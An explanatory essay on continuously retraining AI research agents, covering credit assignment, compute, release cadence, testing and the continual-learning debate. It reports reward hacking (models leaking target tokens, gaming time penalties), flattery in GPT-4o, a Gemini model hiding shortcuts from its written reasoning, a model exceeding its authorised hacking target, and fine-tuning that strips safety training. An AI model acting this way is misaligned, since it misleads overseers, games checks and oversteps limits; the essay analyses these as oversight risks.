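An agent that gets one score at the end of a task has to learn which of its decisions led to that score. Researchers call this credit assignment, and Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it gets harder as tasks get longer. In the example, success may have depended on the hypothesis that version 1 chose on Monday or on a bug that version 4 fixed on Thursday. A simple RL algorithm makes every step in a successful attempt more likely, including those that wasted time, so useful decisions stand out only after many attempts.

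The score also contains very little information. If a task succeeds with probability p, learning the outcome gives on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 10%. The 2,000 daily results therefore provide at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, about the work of 10,000 agents. If the same copies did one-hour coding tasks, they would produce 240,000 results a day, 120 times as many. A numerical score can carry more than one bit, though random variation between experiments uses up part of it.

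Developers can get more training signal from each task by scoring its parts, for example whether the code ran and whether the agent reproduced a known result before trying to improve on it. Written feedback, such as an error message or a reviewer's comments, can also help. Neither method establishes whether the agent would have done better by choosing a different experiment earlier in the task.

The length of the record is less of an obstacle. Composer can take in only about 200,000 tokens at once, but Cursor trains it on tasks that run to millions of tokens by having it summarize its earlier work during training, a step called compaction. RL rewards the final result, so the model also learns to write summaries that help it reach that result.

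### Which results can software score?

Some research has an obvious measure of success. Software can check how accurately a model classifies new pictures, how long it takes to train to a given level of performance, or whether a program runs faster. It is much harder to tell whether an improvement found in a tiny model will hold in one a thousand times larger, or whether a puzzling result deserves another month of work. These judgements may require a large training run or the opinion of several experts.

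Suppose the verdict on a five-day task arrives four weeks after the task ends. With nightly updates, the data would be about 30 model versions old on average, 2 from the task and 28 from the wait. The developer could still train the current model to imitate the best records, which doesn't require fresh data. But until the verdict arrived, daily training would have to rely on a quicker, less reliable score.

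Quick scores can lead to reward hacking even in research with a clear goal. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve the training of a small language model. Several times during development, the models changed the design in a way that let the small model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to rewrite the test to reveal one token at a time.

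Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, ran into a problem much like Composer's broken tool calls. They wanted an agent that used time well, so they subtracted a charge for time from each score:

adjusted score = r − ρδ,

where r is the original score, δ is the time used and ρ is the score the agent could expect to earn per unit of time. A program that crashed on its first line scored zero but used almost no time, so it could beat an honest attempt. They fixed this by charging every failed program for the full time limit and giving it a penalty of −10.

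With the fix, a 4-billion-parameter model scored on average 19.2% higher on machine-learning competitions than one trained with ordinary RL and given the same time. That average leaves out the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. Penalizing an agent for the time it takes makes sense in a competition, but in open-ended research it could teach the agent to avoid slow experiments that are worth running.

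### What happened when researchers tried it

Training makes agents better at machine-learning engineering. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a 35-billion-weight model trained on 5,758 automatically scored tasks to draft, improve, debug and combine programs. On 22 competitions that were not among those tasks, it won medals in 60.61% of attempts, compared with 39.39% for the original model running in the same software. Each attempt had 12 hours on one consumer GPU. On a separate set of scientific tasks, it matched the best known result on 70%, up from 50%.

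Before RL, the model was trained on 26,259 examples, most of them written by another company's model, so it didn't learn only from its own experience. The main comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. The RL stage is still encouraging for a daily loop because it handled experiments that took from minutes to hours. Asynchronous training cut the average step from 97.0 to 50.8 minutes, which allows about 28 steps a day.

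However, the tasks are very different from running a research programme. Classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) make up 87% of the collection. Agents in such experiments also practise the same problems repeatedly. *AceGRPO* used 134 competitions and 400 training steps with eight tasks per step, so each competition came up about 24 times on average.

Si and colleagues came closer to what OpenBrain wants from Agent-2. They trained a 30-billion-weight model to propose ideas for two real problems in language-model training. Another model turned the ideas into code, and the researchers' system ran the experiments. The first problem was to improve a method for teaching mathematics to language models. The average result, with a zero for each idea that failed to run, rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best result in each round did not improve.

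The model had learned to favor safe ideas. On the second problem, speeding up pretraining, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 in the last. The model's reasoning also got shorter, probably because elaborate ideas were more likely to crash. If a safe idea always scores 50 and a risky kind scores 70 one time in ten and otherwise 0, RL discourages the risky kind because it averages only 7. But a research lab would rather have a 70, and 50 tries at the risky kind have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one.

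*Frontis-MA1* addresses this by giving the best attempts in each group much more weight, which made the top scores rise faster during training. The extra weight helps when a group contains a good attempt, but not when the model has stopped trying anything unusual. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, and saw no clear gains.

Models with frozen weights did well on the same two problems by building on the best ideas from earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% on the mathematics problem, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the pretraining time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had cut it to 2.1. Nobody tested whether any of these ideas would work in larger models.

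### Where the computing power goes

In ordinary RL, updating the weights can take more computation than generating the data. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it once, so an efficient system needs only one GPU generating data for every three training. Real systems generate less efficiently and use a larger share of their GPUs for it. Piché and colleagues used 48 GPUs to generate and 80 to train. In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain uses three datacenters to generate data and two to train.

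Research adds the cost of running experiments, which can exceed both. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) measured this cost by replacing experiments with predictions. A frozen copy of the original model read each proposed program and guessed how well it would score. In a third version of the training, they also ran about a tenth of the experiments and used the results to correct the guesses. The scores below are average percentiles among human competitors on new tasks.

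| Source of training scores | GPU-hours, 4-billion model | Score | GPU-hours, 9-billion model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real experiments | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions and some real experiments | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Predictions saved about 70% of the GPU time, which suggests that running experiments had taken roughly that share. If the rest is split between generation and training at a ratio between 1:1 and Cassano's 1:3, updating the weights takes 15% to 23% of the total. For a developer that would have run the agents and their experiments anyway, daily training would then add about 18% to 29% to its GPU time. This is a very rough estimate from small models and short experiments. It also assumes one attempt per task, and repeating every task 16 times would take far more GPU time.

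Using predictions in place of experiments may not bring the same savings in original research. Yang and colleagues prove that a consistent error in the predictions can limit what the agent learns no matter how long it trains, which is why they kept some real experiments. A model can predict fairly well how a familiar method will do in a competition, but it is likely to misjudge a new idea whose result differs from what past work would suggest.

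Real experiments can quickly use a lot of compute. For the pretraining problem, Si and colleagues tested 128 ideas in each round, running each on eight GPUs for 25 minutes, which required 1,024 GPUs at once. Over 68 rounds, that comes to about 29,000 GPU-hours to train one model on one problem. If each of the 10,000 copies in the example kept eight GPUs busy, they would occupy 80,000 GPUs. A frontier developer could afford that, but more hardware would not make a five-day experiment finish sooner.

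### Which obstacles are engineering?

For shorter tasks, developers have solved the engineering problems of moving weights, keeping GPUs busy and recording which model version did what. Another engineering problem is that the programs that generate text and those that train on it can calculate different probabilities from identical weights, and this mismatch can ruin a training run. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that Cursor and Fireworks could remove most of it by accepting a slowdown of a few percent. A lag of four nightly updates also looks manageable if the batches are large, although none of these experiments used tasks that last for days.

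Credit assignment over thousands of decisions and getting RL to improve an agent's best ideas instead of its average ones are both still unsolved. Scoring open-ended results is probably the hardest part, because if the scoring is flawed, a faster training system would only make the agent learn to optimize the flawed score sooner.

A developer could avoid much of this by training the agent only on research tasks, such as making a program faster, that finish within hours and have a clear measure of success. Updating the agent daily on such tasks looks feasible with current methods. This would make the agent better at running and refining experiments, but the developer would still need people, or much slower tests, to decide which experiments were worth running.

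## How often do frontier developers release new models, and why in separate versions?

Frontier developers release a new main model every one to three months, while Cursor replaced Composer's weights every few hours. The table lists the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since January 2025 and leaves out most of their smaller and cheaper models.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
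|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (Feb 5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25) |
| May–August 2025 | GPT-5 (Aug 7) | Claude Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5) | – |
| September–December 2025 | GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18) |
| January–April 2026 | GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
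| May–August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 19), Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| September–early December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Sep 3), GPT-6.2 Astra (mid-November) | Fable 5.1 (Sep 1), Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) | Gemini 4 (October) |

In 2025, the median gap between these models was 73 days at OpenAI, 66 at Anthropic and 143 at Google, though Google had only two gaps. The averages were almost the same as the medians. Releases then sped up. OpenAI released six numbered versions in about 340 days after GPT-5.2, an average of one every 57 days. Anthropic averaged about 39 days between releases and Google about 82. Anthropic's average is low partly because the company alternates between Opus and the larger Fable, and successive Fable models came two to three months apart.

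An agent updated daily would go through 57 versions in the time OpenAI takes to release one. GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 after 29 days, the fastest recent replacement.

### What a release date hides

Developers sometimes change a model without renaming it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One part of GPT-5 did not have separate versions. *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a router that sends each question to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trained the router on live signals, such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. This is continuous training in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the router only chose which model should answer. In the announcement,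 OpenAI does not claim that the models themselves learned this way.

A new model name can also stand for very different amounts of new training. The developer may have pretrained a new base model, done more post-training on an old one, or trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Outsiders mostly had to guess which until November 22, 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), followed on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

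Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any RL. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each position t in a text, the model gives some probability pₜ to the token that actually comes next. The loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ.

If a model gives "chocolate" a 40% chance after "I really like", and "chocolate" is the next token, the loss on that token is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. A better predictor has a lower loss. The loss OpenAI reported fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. OpenAI measured this on its own code and Anthropic used different data, so the heights of the two curves are not comparable.

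Two models built on the same base should have the same loss, however much RL followed. The next table compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. "Claude 3.6" is the common nickname for an update that Anthropic also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

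| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points at the same loss. Equal losses show that better pretraining was not the source of the gains, but they don't prove that the models share a base, since two separate pretraining runs could end at the same loss. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

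*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. This is encouraging for Agent-2, which keeps improving mainly through RL on one set of weights. But OpenAI made those gains in a few large steps, each with its own recipe, so its progress doesn't show whether hundreds of small updates would have worked as well.

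### Pretraining is improving again

A developer that only kept updating an old model would have missed much of the improvement in pretraining loss in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

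Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up nearly as much. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Another possibility, which Mowshowitz reports but doubts, is that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data.

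The simplest explanation of the faster fall is a new base model. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the website LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that the change coincides with a model called Spud, which OpenAI's president had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years, so it may have been catching up. gw does not claim to know this, but thinks METR should have included this explanation. If gw is right, a line through the later models overstates the lasting speed of progress, because much of the fall came from one overdue step.

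A developer can continue pretraining an old model, but a bigger network or a new architecture usually requires training new weights from the start. Cursor did a milder kind of restart for Composer 2.5 by going back to the original Kimi checkpoint.

Training a new model from scratch also takes less computation than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ calculations each. For illustration, 100,000 GPUs, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would do 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days. The experiments needed to develop the training recipe take additional computation. Still, a company that can train a new model in a month has less need to keep training an old one.

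### Models that Anthropic has not released

Kaplan's charts also include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
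| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the most capable one Anthropic uses internally. It scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2, about as much as the Fable line gained in three and a half months between June and November. OpenAI also has a stronger model than any it sells, with a loss of 0.732 compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

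Fable 5.2 has almost the same loss as the August internal model but scores 3.6 points higher. One would expect this if Anthropic kept post-training one base model from August to November while its staff used an early version. Anthropic has not said it did this, and two different base models could also have such similar losses.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had made a similar guess in November about "Model 2", the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August. It shares a date with a public model on a METR chart, so dprkay took the two to be checkpoints of one base. The new figures count against this if Model 2 is the August model in the table, because its loss is 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's.

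The internal models appear one or two months apart, so they give no sign of daily training. But Kaplan chose which models to plot, and a curve with one point per model would look the same even if the weights had changed every night between points. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

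### Every version needs its own tests

Separate versions give a developer time to test each model before releasing it widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists about 40 test results in nine areas, from coding to alignment, and describes experts' attempts to use the model to attack well-defended browsers and operating systems. OpenAI then released the model to a limited set of organisations, and to paying users over the following days.

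Software can repeat most of the 40 tests overnight. The trouble is deciding what to do with the results. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of reporting a loss that isn't real, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

A company that releases a model every two months can easily investigate a false alarm. A company that updates its model daily would get about 20 false alarms in 60 days, and each would either delay an update or make staff more likely to ignore later warnings. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would let more real losses go undetected.

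Tests by human experts take too long to run every night. If a full round of testing takes a week and no version may start work before passing, the agent in use is always seven daily updates behind the newest weights. Its work is then out of date as training data by a week plus the length of the task. The company would also have seven rounds of testing running at once. It could instead run quick tests every day and thorough ones once a month, but then the agent would do most of its work with weights that had passed only the quick tests.

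Old test results are a poor substitute for new ones because behaviour can change a lot between versions. In an OpenAI hacking exercise on models without their usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. One day of training would normally change a model much less than this, but two months of training could change it just as much.

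Tests also become less reliable once a model may have trained on the material they cover. OpenAI worried that Astra's scores might reflect exposure to old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new test from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months. Continuous training makes it harder to keep tests reliable, because any test an agent takes can end up in its later training data unless the developer keeps the test records out.

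### Customers want a model that stays the same

Companies build software that relies on how a model behaves, and a change that looks trivial to the model's developer can break that software. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code, not from a loss of programming ability. A program that ran the answer directly would crash on those marks.

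OpenAI and Anthropic therefore sell access to dated snapshots, whose weights stay fixed until the company retires them. Customers can test a new snapshot before they switch. The need for testing is a strong reason to avoid daily changes to a commercial product, but a weak one for an internal research agent because its users can adapt or ask the training team to undo a change.

### Bad updates can look like good ones

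The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a bad version can pass its tests. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the usual tests looked good, and so did an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. The new version praised users excessively and encouraged rash decisions.

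OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the old version, which took about a day. With daily training, two or three more updates would have built on the faulty one by then, and OpenAI would have had to discard them too. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users who could notice the problem. An agent that only a few hundred employees use could flatter them for longer before anyone noticed, for example by overrating their research ideas.

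Google made a different mistake while training a Gemini model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that the company accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. The model openly discussed 61% fewer of them, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

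Agent-2 would be especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Its developer would rely on the agent's written reasoning to judge whether it had done a day's work honestly, and a faulty penalty would make that reasoning less reliable as evidence even as scores improved. Google could treat the affected run as a mistake and study it, but in a daily loop, the shortcuts the agent left out of its reasoning would already be part of the next day's training data.

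### Safety training can wear off

A developer also has to check that an update has not weakened the model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Training on harmless data also weakened refusals. After training on a general collection of instructions and answers, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied with about 16% of harmful requests, up from less than 1%.

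These were small or old models, and the researchers did not try to protect the safety training. A frontier developer could add safety examples to every update, as it would for any other ability it wanted to keep. It would still have to confirm after each update that this had worked, and it would need to test more than refusals.

Kaplan gives another reason for caution about heavy RL. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a scoring error in even one can teach a model to chase scores in ways that carry over to other work. He links some of the company's recent alignment incidents to faulty environments. He also published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining had lower (better) scores: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

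He calls this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested. If the pattern holds, it is a reason to build a better base model rather than keep adding RL to an old one. An agent that never finishes training would also keep being trained in new environments, and its developer would have to find the faulty ones while the agent was learning from them.

### Why developers might still speed up

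Competition has shortened the intervals between releases. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but by August 2026 Epoch AI had found no other model that led for much more than three months. OpenAI reportedly declared a "code red" over rivals such as Gemini 3 on December 1, 2025, and announced GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, as Willison noted at the time. This pressure gives companies an obvious reason to shorten testing.

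Internal use gives developers another reason, since a better model helps the staff who are building the next one. But most of that benefit does not require daily updates. If capability rises by g points a year and the company replaces its model every T days, the model in use is on average

gT/730

points behind the newest weights. The Fable models gained about 23 points a year between June and November. At that rate, replacing the model every 57 days leaves staff 1.8 points behind on average, weekly replacement 0.2 points, and daily replacement 0.03. Going from two months to one week captures nearly all of the gain.

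This calculation assumes that progress is equally fast however often the weights change. *AI 2027* assumes that daily updates speed it up, because each day's better agent produces better data for the next day. If that effect is large, daily updates would raise g, and the case for them would be much stronger. The published loss curves and release dates don't show how large the effect is.

Proposals to slow frontier AI development could either encourage or discourage continuous training. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to pretraining loss that none would cross until it had reached certain safety milestones. Kaplan objects that such a cap would encourage companies to use smaller base models and much more RL. A company that could not pretrain a better base model would have more reason to keep training the one it had, so a limit on loss alone might make a continuously trained model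 like Agent-2 more attractive.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that after finishing a new model that advances the frontier, a developer should wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This rule suits separate versions because each has a clear end to its training. If an agent's weights changed every day, the developer would have to either restart the waiting period daily, and so never use the agent, or decide how much the weights may change before they count as a new model.

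## Is continual learning a bottleneck to AGI?

A developer would have more reason to put up with the trouble of daily updates if the inability to learn from experience were the main thing holding AI back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that it was a huge obstacle, and people who follow AI closely have debated this ever since. They often conflate three claims: that AI needs continual learning to do most office jobs, that it needs it to count as AGI, and that it needs it to automate AI research. An AI that never learns how one company likes its invoices handled might still be excellent at making training runs faster, so continual learning could be necessary for most office jobs but not for automating AI research. The claim about research matters most to a developer considering building Agent-2.

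### Can an AI do a job without learning on it?

Patel (2025) began with his own podcast, where he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. The bigger problem was that the models did not improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, while a model began every session with the abilities it had at release. He wrote that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. Anthropic's Trenton Bricken had told him that companies would still automate white-collar tasks within five years in that case, because collecting data on each kind of task is easy enough.

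The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that employers spend years training people, while Patel had put far less work into his tools. He suggested that Patel could collect good examples of his own edits and include them in every prompt, or use them to train a LoRA adapter. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve these tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers.

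These replies work better for transcripts than for a case in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. At a dinner, a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many small judgements of this kind, so nobody would build a training pipeline for each one.

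Whether a pipeline is worth building depends on how many people share the task. Suppose it costs $20,000 and saves a $60-an-hour worker ten minutes a day, worth $10. For one worker, it pays for itself after 2,000 working days, or about eight years. For a thousand workers with the same task, it takes two days. Developers therefore have good reason to train models to use Excel and web browsers, but little reason to train them on one laboratory's slides, which a person can learn to read on the job.

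Greenblatt also objected that on most useful tasks, AI agents fail for other reasons before a lack of continual learning matters. In mid-2025, agents could not match a software engineer who had three hours for a job, usually because they got confused or worked badly. This objection has weakened as models have improved. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He is still only one employer, but the contrast supports his claim because it shows that a model can solve very hard problems and still fail to learn what a particular podcast needs.

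However, wide economic use may not require an AI that can replace an employee. Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thought that models stuck at roughly their mid-2025 level, with no continual learning, would still have a "transformational impact". Companies would reorganise their work around what the models could do. Patel's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about replacing whole jobs than about how much money AI can make.

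### Are notes and prompts good enough?

Patel compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played. The instructions get longer and better, but no student plays well on the first try just from reading them.

Mowshowitz doubted the comparison, because a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, build tools, and retry from exactly the same state as often as necessary. He was confident that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. Perhaps he could, but someone would have to do that engineering for every new skill, which was Patel's complaint.

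Patel accepted that models learn within a session. When he rewrote the opening paragraphs of an essay they were drafting together, the model's later suggestions improved, but by the next session it had lost this feel for his style. Session summaries did not solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because its summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason into the code as a comment. This should work whenever someone can put the lesson into words, but much of what an experienced editor knows is hard to write down.

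In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the goal of making AI learn the way people do. He argued that early aircraft designers took inspiration from birds, but that the AI industry is now trying to get from the Wright brothers' plane to the Boeing 737. Language models already reason differently from people, and he expected systems built from them to learn continually in a different way too. He thought better memory, more context and larger models would be enough. Lambert and Patel disagree less than it first appears, because both expect useful AI systems to learn over time, but Lambert thinks this can happen without a breakthrough in updating weights.

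The case for relying on context has become stronger since. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast set it out using the common observation that new employees often take six months or more to become worth their pay. If those six months fitted into the context window, the model might never need new weights. A rough calculation shows how far away this is. At reading speed, about 5 tokens a second, 1,000 hours of work come to

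5 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 18 million tokens,

or 18 times a million-token window. In a standard language model, each token is compared with all the earlier ones, so a text 18 times as long needs 18², or 324, times as many comparisons. Developers have cheaper designs, and an employee doesn't need to remember every word. But the estimate covers only text, and a video editor also has to remember pictures and sound.

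Besides having limited context length, models in 2025 got little out of very long contexts, according to one reader of Patel's June essay who had worked on long-context models for almost three years. The reader agreed that learning in context was the right approach, but had found that the first few examples helped a lot and further ones soon added little. Models have improved at this since, and some now get substantially better at a board game over ten games while their weights stay frozen.

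Updating the weights separately for each customer also makes the model less efficient to run, because a GPU runs a model efficiently only when many conversations use the same weights at once. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay by Patel, estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs best with more than 2,400 conversations at a time. A single user with a private copy might need over 100 times as much computation for each answer. Small adapters could avoid much of this inefficiency, because customers could share the main weights. Agent-2 wouldn't have this problem, since thousands of copies would be running on the same weights inside one company.

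### Does AGI require it?

The answer depends largely on what counts as AGI, so Patel and Lambert could agree on what models can do and still give opposite answers. Patel's December essay defines AGI as AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. By that standard, AGI requires continual learning if more than 5% of those jobs do, which his macrophage example makes easy to believe. Lambert considers current models AGI already, so for him continual learning can't be a requirement.

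Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects more fundamentally that language models learn to predict what a person would say, when an intelligent agent should learn from what happens after it acts. Patel summarised the case in 2025 by saying that a model trained only on pre-1900 text would probably not have come up with relativity. An architecture that learned on the job would also need no separate training phase.

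Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build such agents. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be updated continuously. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. OpenBrain follows only part of his advice, since it keeps training Agent-2 but relies heavily on synthetic data.

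Sutton's objection is weaker against today's models than against pure text predictors, because RL already makes them learn from the results of their own attempts, although this stops at release. Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026, so such systems can clearly do more than repeat what people have written. The same essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees hardly any sign so far that AI can pose important new questions or open up new areas of mathematics. A weaker version of Sutton's objection therefore still applies to original ideas, though not to difficult proofs.

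Sutton also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that resets little-used neurons. However, Dohare and colleagues tested the method on loss of plasticity, so Sutton needs other evidence for his claim about forgetting.

In late 2025, two prominent AI researchers agreed with Patel that the problem is important. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, expected "some major update to how we do algorithms for LLMs" and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution. His better-known estimate of a decade was for agents becoming truly useful, not for continual learning. Neither view implies that AGI would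 be impossible without weight updates.

Patel's June essay also claims that continual learning could quickly take AI beyond AGI to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) without any new algorithms. People can share what they learn only slowly, but copies of a model could merge their experience, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy.

Greenblatt replied that this might not happen quickly if efficient learning took a lot of computation. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each example as the best people do, using no more computation than a brain, existing hardware would soon make it vastly superhuman. He therefore expected early systems either to learn less from each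 example or to use much more computation on it.

By December, Patel had become more cautious about pooling too. He wrote that the first thousand AI consultants might each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. He suggested that learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. If total learning grew with the square root of that number, for example, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply total learning by about 32 instead of 1,000. The same limit could apply to Agent-2 if its copies spent much of their time on similar experiments.

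### Has continual learning arrived in 2026?

In June 2025 Patel made two forecasts on which he would take an even bet. By 2028, AI would do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand his preferences as deeply as a human editor would.

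In his December essay, he expected more gradual progress but gave a similar date. In June he had predicted a huge jump in the value of models once continual learning was solved, though he expected a broken early version first. In December he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made useful in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He thought labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032. He expected rivals to copy the first partial version soon, so he no longer thought the company that developed it would gain a large, lasting lead.

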